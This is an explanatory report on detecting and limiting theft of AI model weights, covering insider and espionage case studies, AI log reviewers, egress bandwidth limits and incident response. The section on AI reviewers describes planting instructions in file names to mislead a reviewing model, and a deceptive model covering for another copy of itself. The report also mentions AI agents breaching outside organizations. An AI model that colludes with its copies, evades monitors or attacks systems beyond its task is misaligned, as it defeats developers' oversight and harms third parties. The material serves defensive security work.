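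Google logged employees' network activity, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and a separate system monitored certain transfers for data loss. Google also gathered badge scans, login addresses and two-factor logins in one database, which automated tools and analysts checked regularly. The system was supposed to produce an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team if someone's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another.

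Ding got around these measures by copying text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading those. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). A fixed rule can miss this kind of copying, much as a search by hash misses a converted checkpoint.

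Comparing Ding's uploads with a baseline of ordinary use might have worked better. According to The Wire China, he uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within about three months. That looks like a lot for one engineer's personal account, although only Google would know how unusual it was.

Google first noticed Ding in early December 2023, after he uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the security team suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. On December 8, an investigator interviewed him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and closed the case.

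Google already had logs of the earlier uploads but searched them only around December 29, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup.

| What happened | When | When Google reviewed the evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 files uploaded to one personal account | May 2022 to May 2023 | About December 29, 2023 | 8 to 19 months |
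| More files uploaded to another personal account | December 2, 2023 | By December 8, 2023 | 6 days at most |
| A colleague scanned Ding's badge | December 4, 6 and 8, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 | 3 weeks |

The December alert was correct, and a person investigated it within days but made the mistake of looking only at the 66 files. A search of Ding's other uploads would presumably have revealed the theft three weeks earlier. The delay mattered because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so the download came after the interview. When an alert names a person, a developer should search that person's full history before closing the case.

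The search in late December worked only because Google had kept its logs. If Google had deleted them after a year, it would have lost the first seven months of uploads, and after 90 days, every upload to the first account.

The badge records were false because Ding, who was in China in early December, had asked another employee to scan his badge at the entrance so that he would appear to be at work in California. In principle the false scans should have helped Google, because the Impossible Location Signal was meant to detect a login from China on the same day as a badge scan in California. The U.S. Department of Justice mentions no such alert in its account of the investigation, and says Google discovered the scans from camera footage. Perhaps Ding's connection appeared to come from the United States, or someone dismissed the alert. Because a badge scan doesn't show who carried the badge,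 a developer that relies on this check for its weight store should also keep video of the door.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

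### How the State Department noticed Storm-0558

The other case involves the stolen signing key and forged tokens mentioned earlier. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used them to read email at 22 organizations. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

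Microsoft's mail system accepted the forged tokens as valid, so the intruders looked like ordinary users who had signed in correctly. They also sometimes connected from servers near their victims, probably to blend in. A rule that flagged failed logins or distant locations could easily have missed them.

The State Department noticed because it had paid for a premium license that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. Its security team had used the log to list every application that accessed the department's mailboxes, and had set alerts for anything unusual. Another rule compared each application's activity with its normal baseline. Both the fixed list and the baseline were based on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access.

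On June 15, 2023, the team found anomalies in access to the mail system. The next day, a rule it had named "Big Yellow Taxi" produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The team rated the event moderately serious but investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft that day.

The analysts also looked at whose mail the intruders had read. Several of the accounts belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, which made an innocent explanation much less likely. Analysts reviewing a weight log could similarly check which models were read. Three odd reads of an unreleased model deserve more attention than three odd reads of different old checkpoints, which might be a researcher's experiment.

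The department's method resembles narrowing. Thousands of people may read mail at any moment, but they use a limited number of applications, and a new application is rare enough to investigate. The department also chose a good log. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recreated much of the attack and concluded that the intruders couldn't have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed records. Key release records serve a similar purpose for encrypted weights.

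Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logging, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analyzed the log in detail because it was so large. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on June 23. Microsoft first dated the theft of the department's data to June 21, but later found that the intruders had got in on June 6. Commerce couldn't check these dates itself, because Microsoft had never collected the detailed records for customers without the premium license. A developer that turns on read logging only after a suspected theft will likewise have no record of earlier reads.

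The stolen key worked much like a decoy after Microsoft revoked it. Microsoft's own systems no longer used the key, so any attempt to sign something with it had to come from the intruders, which let Microsoft identify their activity with high confidence. A developer could do the same by regularly retiring the keys to its checkpoints and setting an alert for any attempt to use an old one. Some alerts would come from forgotten programs with outdated settings, which are also worth finding.

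The theft of the signing key, which nobody noticed at the time, is the closest parallel to a theft of weights. Microsoft had no log of the key leaving. It investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key, and nine months after discovering the intrusion it still didn't know. It discovered the loss only because the intruders had to use the key on Microsoft's servers. Someone who steals model weights can run them on other computers, so a developer that misses the theft itself may have no later chance to detect it.

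### Using AI to review the records

Software can apply fixed rules to any number of records, but until recently only people could investigate an alert by reading the ticket, checking the job's code and judging whether the explanation made sense. AI models can now do at least some of this. Anthropic aims to have AI searching its central records by January 1, 2027, as part of a goal it calls "eyes on everything". Besides theft, the company wants to detect sabotage and any manipulation of its model training by insiders, attackers or the models themselves.

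It has set the same deadline for a system that investigates misuse of its products with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks. That system will look at customers' activity rather than access to weights, but both tasks involve finding a pattern across many events that look harmless individually.

AI review is the best argument against relying so heavily on narrowing. Suppose an AI reviewer dismisses 98% of the 50 false alarms a day from the earlier example and passes on 90% of real thefts. People would then handle one false alarm a day, or about 410 for each theft caught. That is almost as good as checking only the non-standard reads, and researchers wouldn't have to give up any freedom.

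It is unclear whether real systems come close to this. Anthropic's public roadmap doesn't include an accuracy figure for its planned reviewer. The company's existing review of its AI agents, described earlier, passes about 50 cases a week to people out of more than 200 million decisions. People can handle that many, but the figure doesn't show how many bad decisions the system let through. Better figures may exist privately. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, suggests risk indicators for developers to report, with those on insider threats meant mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

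An AI reviewer can make mistakes, and they would be hard to notice. If there were one theft a year, a developer would need decades of real cases to measure the reviewer's detection rate. The developer's security staff could stage fake thefts instead. If the reviewer caught 29 out of 29, the developer could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of similar thefts, although a real thief might try something quite different.

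Without such tests, it is hard to tell whether a log reviewer that finds nothing for a year is working perfectly or is useless. The result is easier to interpret when there are other reviews to compare it with. Anthropic used to check a sample of its training data routinely for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It stopped because the check found nothing that its other reviews had missed, which seems reasonable if those reviews covered the same data.

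A thief can also try to manipulate the reviewer. File names can contain hidden instructions, as discussed earlier, but a plausible lie may be enough. An engineer could write in a ticket that the head of research had urgently requested a copy for a new data center. A human analyst might believe this too, but could phone the head of research to check. Another problem arises if the reviewer runs on the same model as an AI agent it is reviewing. The two may share blind spots, and if the model has learned to deceive its developer, one copy might cover for another.

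The usual reply is that the AI reviewer needs only limited power. A developer can let it raise alarms but not cancel those from fixed rules and decoys, so fooling it doesn't silence those alarms. The developer can also add a second model from a different developer and have people recheck a random sample of what both models dismissed. Another option is to show the reviewer only information the thief didn't write, such as the bytes read and the destination, and withhold file names and ticket descriptions.

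This reply is convincing for thefts that a rule would catch anyway, but weaker for a theft hidden in an ordinary job, where the AI reviewer may be the only safeguard. Withholding text from the reviewer also removes much of its advantage over simpler software, because it can no longer judge whether the stated reason for a read makes sense. A developer could instead use two reviewers, one that sees only the numbers and one that also sees the text, and send any disagreement to a person.

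For now, AI reviewers are probably best used on the tens of thousands of standard jobs a day that no person would otherwise check. If the developer has kept non-standard reads down to about 20 a day, people can still investigate each one themselves.

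## Whether an alarm can come before the weights are gone

An alarm prevents a loss only if someone can stop the transfer in time. A fast connection can carry a whole model out of a data center in minutes, so a developer that wants time to react has to limit in advance how fast data can leave.

### Transfer time and response time

Two quantities decide the outcome:

- transfer time = size of the weights in bits ÷ outbound bandwidth in bits per second
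- response time = record delivery + analysis + human triage + cut-off

The response time is the sum of four delays. Record delivery is the time a log record takes to reach the monitoring system, analysis is the time a program takes to flag it, triage is the time a person takes to decide whether the alarm is real, and cut-off is the time it takes to stop the transfer. If the response takes longer than the transfer, the thief gets all the weights. Otherwise, the thief gets an amount of data equal to the bandwidth times the response time.

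Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second (Gbit/s), 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s and 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second (Mbit/s).

Suppose a job starts sending a 1-terabyte model to an outside address. The cloud provider delivers logs in batches, so the record of the transfer arrives five minutes later, and a program flags it within another minute. The engineer on call spends 30 minutes waking up, reading the ticket and phoning the job's owner, then four minutes closing the connection. In those 40 minutes, the thief gets 300 gigabytes at 1 Gbit/s, but at 100 Gbit/s the thief has the whole model before the record arrives.

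These delays are invented, and a developer should measure its own. But faster logging would probably not help much. A system like WinSeal, which delivers records in milliseconds, would only shorten this response from 40 minutes to 35, because one person's work causes most of the delay.

### How much of a model a thief needs

The first formula should use the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which RAND calls the effective size. It can be far smaller than the file on disk, because a thief can leave out the optimizer's state and copy the weights at 4-bit precision, even if the developer runs the model at higher precision.

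An attacker may also need only part of a model. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parts. RAND warns that a portion of the weights, such as 25%, might provide dangerous capabilities, though it presents this as a possibility and not a finding.

The table applies these reductions to Kimi K3.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
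|---|---|---|---|
| A full training checkpoint | 28 TB | 2.6 days | 259 days |
| The 16-bit weights | 5.6 TB | 12 hours | 52 days |
| The 4-bit weights | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 13 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 0.35 TB | 47 minutes | 3.2 days |

A developer that planned around the checkpoint's size would overestimate its time to respond by a factor of up to 80. RAND recommends assuming that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the model's size in memory, and preferably smaller still.

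Compression could shrink the copy further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a thief who controls an inference server and hides the weights in its responses. If n accounts collect those responses, the theft takes

days = M ÷ (c × s × E × n)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the number of times compression shrinks it, E is the number of bits the service sends each account per day, and s is the fraction of those bits that can carry hidden data. The model assumes a fixed chance p of detection each day, so the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p) to the power of the number of days.

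For example, 10,000 accounts that each receive 100 hidden bits a second would need 130 days to collect 1.4 terabytes. With a 1% chance of detection each day, the thief would have a 27% chance of finishing. If compression reduced the data to a quarter of that size, the theft would take 32 days and the chance would rise to 72%.

Assuming a fixed daily chance of detection is a big simplification. A monitor that adds up evidence across responses becomes more likely to detect the theft as the amount of hidden data grows, however many days the thief takes. Compression would still help the thief by reducing the amount of data to hide, but working faster would not. RAND recommends adding up unusual behavior across all users as well as for each one, so that a developer can detect an attack that uses many fake accounts.

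### How long intruders go unnoticed

The 40-minute response depends on the first suspicious record setting off an alarm. Without an alarm, the thief has until someone happens to discover the intrusion.

The best figures on dwell time, the time from break-in to discovery, come from Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Spies and dishonest employees are among the people most likely to want a frontier model, so 122 days is the better guide for a weight store.

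These figures don't directly measure the time available for copying. An intruder has to find the weights first, which leaves less time to copy them. On the other hand, the median leaves out intrusions that nobody has discovered yet.

The table shows how much of a 1-terabyte model could leave before a response, depending on the speed of the connection.

| Outbound bandwidth | Automatic response, 10 seconds | Person on call, 40 minutes | Median dwell time, 14 days | Median for espionage, 122 days |
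|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 125 GB | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.25 GB | 300 GB | Everything | Everything |
| 10 Mbit/s | 12.5 MB | 3 GB | Everything | Everything |
| 1 Mbit/s | 1.25 MB | 300 MB | 151 GB | Everything |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 0.13 MB | 30 MB | 15 GB | 132 GB |

With a limit of 10 Mbit/s, a developer loses 0.3% of the model if it has a working alarm and all of it if it has no alarm. A moderate limit is therefore useful only if detection is good, and a developer that doesn't trust its detection needs a far lower limit.

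Mandiant attributes the rise in dwell time partly to intruders who hide in edge devices, such as routers and VPN servers, which usually lack standard monitoring tools. This is a particular problem for a weight store because a developer would record outgoing traffic, and might limit it, at the router on the edge of the cluster. An intruder who controls that router could falsify the records and remove the limit.

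According to Kutscher, organizations first detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of the cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, they presumably learned of it from someone else. But if a thief runs stolen weights privately, outsiders may never notice the theft.

Defenders also have less time to act on an early, minor warning. Criminal groups that specialize in break-ins often hand their access to a second group, which does the serious damage. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent, which is hard for a team that already has too many alerts.

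Two incidents in 2026 involving AI developers' own models give some idea of how long discovery can take, though neither was a theft of weights. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were the likely source, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A 10 Mbit/s connection could have carried 970 gigabytes in the nine days from July 11 to July 20.

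The delay in detection is less clear in the other case. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30 and that the tests dated back to April. The disclosure date doesn't show when Anthropic first noticed the breaches, so the delay may have been much shorter than three months.

### How low a limit has to be

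A developer can turn the formula around to find the highest safe speed:

maximum bandwidth = acceptable loss in bits ÷ time until detection

If the developer is willing to lose at most 10% of a 500-gigabyte model and detection takes 11 days, total outflow must stay under about 420 kilobits a second (kbit/s). The table gives the limits for longer delays and for an effective size a tenth as large.

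| Time until detection | Limit based on 500 GB | Limit based on an effective size of 50 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (the median for 2024) | 421 kbit/s | 42 kbit/s |
| 14 days (the median for 2025) | 331 kbit/s | 33 kbit/s |
| 122 days (the median for espionage) | 38 kbit/s | 3.8 kbit/s |
| 400 days | 12 kbit/s | 1.2 kbit/s |

The last row is plausible. Kutscher reports that intrusions using BRICKSTORM went undetected for nearly 400 days. BRICKSTORM is malware that runs in the memory of network devices and often survives attempts to remove it.

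These limits cover the total outflow, including legitimate traffic. If a developer has ten connections and limits each to 33 kbit/s, a thief who can use all ten can send out 330 kbit/s.

### The limits that Anthropic and RAND describe

Unusually, Anthropic has said publicly that it uses egress limits to protect weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on data leaving the environments that hold its weights, and calls them more experimental than its other new measures. The long-term aim is to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised Anthropic's systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

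Anthropic also reports a more immediate benefit. To set the limits, it had to work out what data was leaving and why, and this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The claim is plausible because a security team can't recognize an unusual transfer until it knows which transfers are normal.

Anthropic's account doesn't include the limits, so outsiders can't apply the formula to them. The security standard that these controls support excludes state attackers and sophisticated insiders. Those are the people who might copy weights slowly for months, and stopping them requires the lowest limits. The standard also covers partners that host Anthropic's models. The controls Anthropic lists for them include audit logging but don't mention egress limits.

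One of RAND's SL3 options lets researchers run any code on the weights, provided total output stays below a cap such as 1% of the model's size per year. The server might have one connection that only accepts code and data, and another that returns results at up to 400 kilobytes an hour.

RAND describes that speed as about 100 bits a second, but it is actually about 111 bytes, or 889 bits, a second. RAND may have confused bits with bytes. The mistake doesn't weaken the protection much, because a thief would still get only 3.5 gigabytes in a year. But a developer that limited its equipment to 100 bits a second would give researchers about a ninth of the output that RAND's example allows.

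RAND's suggested quotas for researchers are much looser. Fifty accounts with one gigabyte a month each could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte model, although the stated goal is less than 1%. RAND points out that theft at this speed would be so slow that it would be less feasible or useful. This argument works well for a single dishonest researcher, but it is weak if an intruder controls all 50 accounts.

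At SL4, the developer must use hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to limit every network connection out of the protected environment. An intruder can't change a cable with software, so the limit still works if the router is compromised. RAND suggests a total limit of about 5% of the model's size per year but says more research is needed to set the figure accurately. If the effective size is a tenth of the stored size, an intruder could remove a useful copy in two years at that rate.

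The table compares RAND's figures for a 1-terabyte model with an effective size of 100 gigabytes.

| Level | RAND's example | Time to remove 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SL3, research server | 400 kilobytes an hour | 28 years |
| SL3, researchers' quotas | 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts | 2 months |
| SL4 | 5% of the model's size a year, over all network connections | 2 years |
| SL5 | 50 GB a month from an isolated network, in any form | 2 months |

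At SL5, several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and RAND expects such transfers to be rare, so the SL5 figure may be less weak than it looks. A developer at SL5 must also meet the SL4 requirements, so the 50-gigabyte cap probably matters most for discs and drives that people carry out.

### Why experts disagree about limits

RAND reports a "heated debate" about rate limits among the experts it interviewed. Some thought the limits were extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

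The two sides may have had different systems in mind. A researcher who wants a score or a graph from an experiment needs only a few kilobytes of output, so a strict limit would hardly affect the work. A public service has to send text all day. If a server holding the 1.4-terabyte Kimi K3 could send only 5% of the weights' size each year, its limit would be 70 gigabytes. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 555 tokens a second, or 11 simultaneous responses at 50 tokens a second each, and a busy server would probably need more.

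The limit also becomes less useful as the service grows. If a developer has 1,000 such servers and gives each its own 5% limit, the servers can together send 70 terabytes a year. An attacker who controls them all could take all 1.4 terabytes in about a week.

A developer can partly solve this problem by separating its traffic. It could send customers' responses through one connection that carries only text, use inference verification to detect data hidden in them, and set a very low limit on all other outbound traffic. It could also reduce legitimate traffic, for example by removing the thousands of tokens of reasoning that a model may write before its answer, before the response leaves the protected network. Evaluations can run inside that network and send out only their results.

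Output limits work only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output. RAND warns that they may fail if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. A model as small as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about 65 gigabytes, would take under nine minutes to copy out at 1 Gbit/s, and could be copied out within six weeks under RAND's SL5 cap. Limits are therefore a good defense for today's largest models but a poor one for small models, including small versions of large ones.

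### Isolated networks

RAND offers an isolated network as another SL3 option. It has no connection to the outside, which in effect sets the network limit to zero. Engineers can run any code on the weights and view unlimited output, but only on machines with USB, Bluetooth and other external connections disabled, in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. A thief would have to memorize the weights or write them down. RAND considers the approach promising for work that needs the most flexibility, though it is expensive and hard to scale.

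In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks, and that its egress limits were a step in that direction. On May 5, 2026, it reported that its initial discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also postponed the first phase of its research on them from May 15 to September 30.

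By October 19, Anthropic was more optimistic. It reported that it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It now plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

This is real progress, but the prototypes leave out an important part of the problem. Anthropic reported that it had not focused on physical security to match, and it didn't publish the effect on productivity. An inference system that serves customers also has to send answers out, so "isolated" presumably means a very restricted connection rather than none, and the system would still need an egress limit.

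Isolation is harder for training. If the developer trains one model in several data centers, the data centers have to exchange huge amounts of data, and any link fast enough for this could also carry the weights. The developer would have to keep each run in one building, or treat all the buildings and the links between them as a single protected network.

### Stopping a transfer without waiting for a person

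Triage takes up most of the response time, so the biggest improvement comes from acting before a person looks at the alarm. Developers can do this in several ways, each of which stops a different part of a theft.

Revoking a credential blocks new requests for weights but doesn't affect data the thief has already read. Revocation takes effect immediately only if the storage service checks for revoked tokens. If it doesn't, the developer should issue tokens that expire within minutes.

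The simplest safeguard is access that expires by itself, which needs no alarm. Under Anthropic's two-party control, any employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then times out, so an intruder who takes over the employee's account the next day would have to make a new request.

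A developer can stop a theft even after the transfer has finished by withholding the decryption key. A thief who copies an encrypted checkpoint in 80 seconds still can't use it without the key, so the developer could have the key service automatically block requests while an alarm is unresolved. This fails if the thief already has the key or copies decrypted weights from a GPU's memory.

Closing a connection stops a transfer whatever credentials or keys the thief has, but the developer can do this only where it has the equipment for it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the networks connecting AI chips have no points where traffic can be inspected or rules enforced. The developer would have to block the transfer at the server or at the edge of the cluster, after the thief had copied the weights from one GPU to another.

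Slowing the connection is a useful compromise. If an alarm automatically reduces a job's outbound speed from 1 Gbit/s to 1 Mbit/s, the thief gets 300 megabytes during a 40-minute response instead of 300 gigabytes. If the alarm is false, the job's owner has a slow connection for 40 minutes.

The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on how much the developer shuts down. Suppose the detector from the earlier example raises 50 false alarms a day, each of which stops work for 40 minutes, at the same hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour:

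| What each alarm stops | Cost per false alarm | Cost of 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| One job on 100 GPUs | $133 | $6,700 |
| A whole cluster of 100,000 GPUs | $133,000 | $6.7 million |

An operator can reasonably stop one job in response to an alarm, but not the whole cluster every time. Closing only the cluster's outside connection would often be much less disruptive than stopping its GPUs, because a training run can usually continue without that connection. On an inference cluster, however, closing it would cut off every customer.

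An attacker might also set off alarms deliberately, to disrupt the developer or to frustrate staff into turning off the automatic response. A developer could start with responses that are easy to reverse, such as slowing a job or delaying a key, and reserve a full shutdown for strong evidence, such as a request for a decoy's key during a large transfer to an unknown address.

Someone must also have the authority to order that shutdown at any hour. RAND asks for a qualified team on call around the clock at SL2. At SL4, it asks that the security team have enough power to resist pressure from developers, product managers and executives. At SL5, it puts the security of the weights ahead of keeping the system running.

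The developer should test the whole sequence instead of adding up estimates for each stage. For SL4, RAND recommends placing software inside the protected environment that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an outside server. By also timing each stage, the developer could work out how much data could have left before the cut-off. It should run some of these tests at night and during busy periods, when the response is likely to be slowest.

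### Routes that a limit does not cover

People can carry weights out of a building much faster than a slow network can send them. A thief could copy 1.4 terabytes of weights to a small portable drive in 23 minutes at one gigabyte a second. Limiting the cluster's internet connection would not slow this down.

Developers can ban phones, laptops and storage devices near the weights and remove or seal the machines' USB ports, as RAND's SL4 measures require. At SL5, RAND requires that any storage device used to take information off an isolated network hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, or 14 gigabytes for a 1.4-terabyte model.

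A strict network limit can also make the network too slow to send a new model to a second data center, so the developer has to send it on encrypted drives. Each drive needs its own record of who loaded it, who carried it and when it arrived. The developer should send the key separately, and only after someone at the other end confirms that they have the drive, so that anyone who steals the drive on the way doesn't have the key.

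A thief could also get around the limit during an approved transfer. A developer copying a model to a new site over the network has to raise the limit for a few hours, and a thief could change the destination or add a second one. The exception should apply to only one destination, one checkpoint and a fixed number of bytes, and should end automatically when the copy finishes.

Limits also don't protect copies outside the environment they cover, such as those on laptops, in backups or on a partner's servers. An attacker can move a forgotten copy out over an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection in hours, however slow the main cluster's connection is.

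A competitor may not need the weights. In a distillation attack, which Kutscher lists among the threats to valuable models, someone collects a model's answers and uses them to train another model. This involves no unauthorized read of the weights, so the developer has to look for the attack in its customers' activity.

### What the records are worth after a theft

If the alarm comes too late, the developer has to find out what the thief took. The key service may show which checkpoint the thief unlocked, and the storage log may show how much of it the thief read. This matters because losing an early checkpoint of an abandoned model is a much smaller problem than losing the final version of an unreleased one.

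The amount stolen matters as well as the version. RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights would be useful to a thief, though it cautions that this could change, and it says that 25% might be dangerous. The developer may therefore need records of how many bytes the thief read, and ideally which parts of the file, to tell a failed attempt from a disastrous one.

An egress limit helps even if the thief destroyed those records. A connection limited to 1 Mbit/s can't have carried more than 151 gigabytes in 14 days. If the developer knows when the intrusion began and is confident that the thief had no other way to send data out, it can put an upper bound on the loss. Without a limit or a log, it has to assume that the thief took everything.

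The beginning of an intrusion is often the hardest part to establish. With the 90-day log retention that Kutscher calls standard, a developer would have no records of the first 310 days of a 400-day intrusion. The developer might then close the route the thief used last month but miss the original way in.

While investigators work out who read the weights, the developer can cancel every credential the thief might have used, without first deciding whether the account's owner is guilty.

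The findings also determine whom to warn. At SL2, RAND asks developers to report severe breaches, even suspected ones, to law enforcement and others affected. At SL4, employees should also know how to report outside the company, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved. If the thief got in through a compromised software package, other developers that use the package need to know quickly. If the stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon, the government needs to know which model it was and what it can do.

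A warning may be unclear because the industry has no standard terms for incidents like weight theft, which the Foundation for American Innovation lists among the gaps in current data center standards. "Unauthorized access to model weights" could mean that someone opened a file for a second or copied an entire frontier model. The developer should state which model was involved, the largest amount that could have left, whether the thief had the key, and which of these facts it has confirmed. It can send this on the first day and correct it as the investigation continues.
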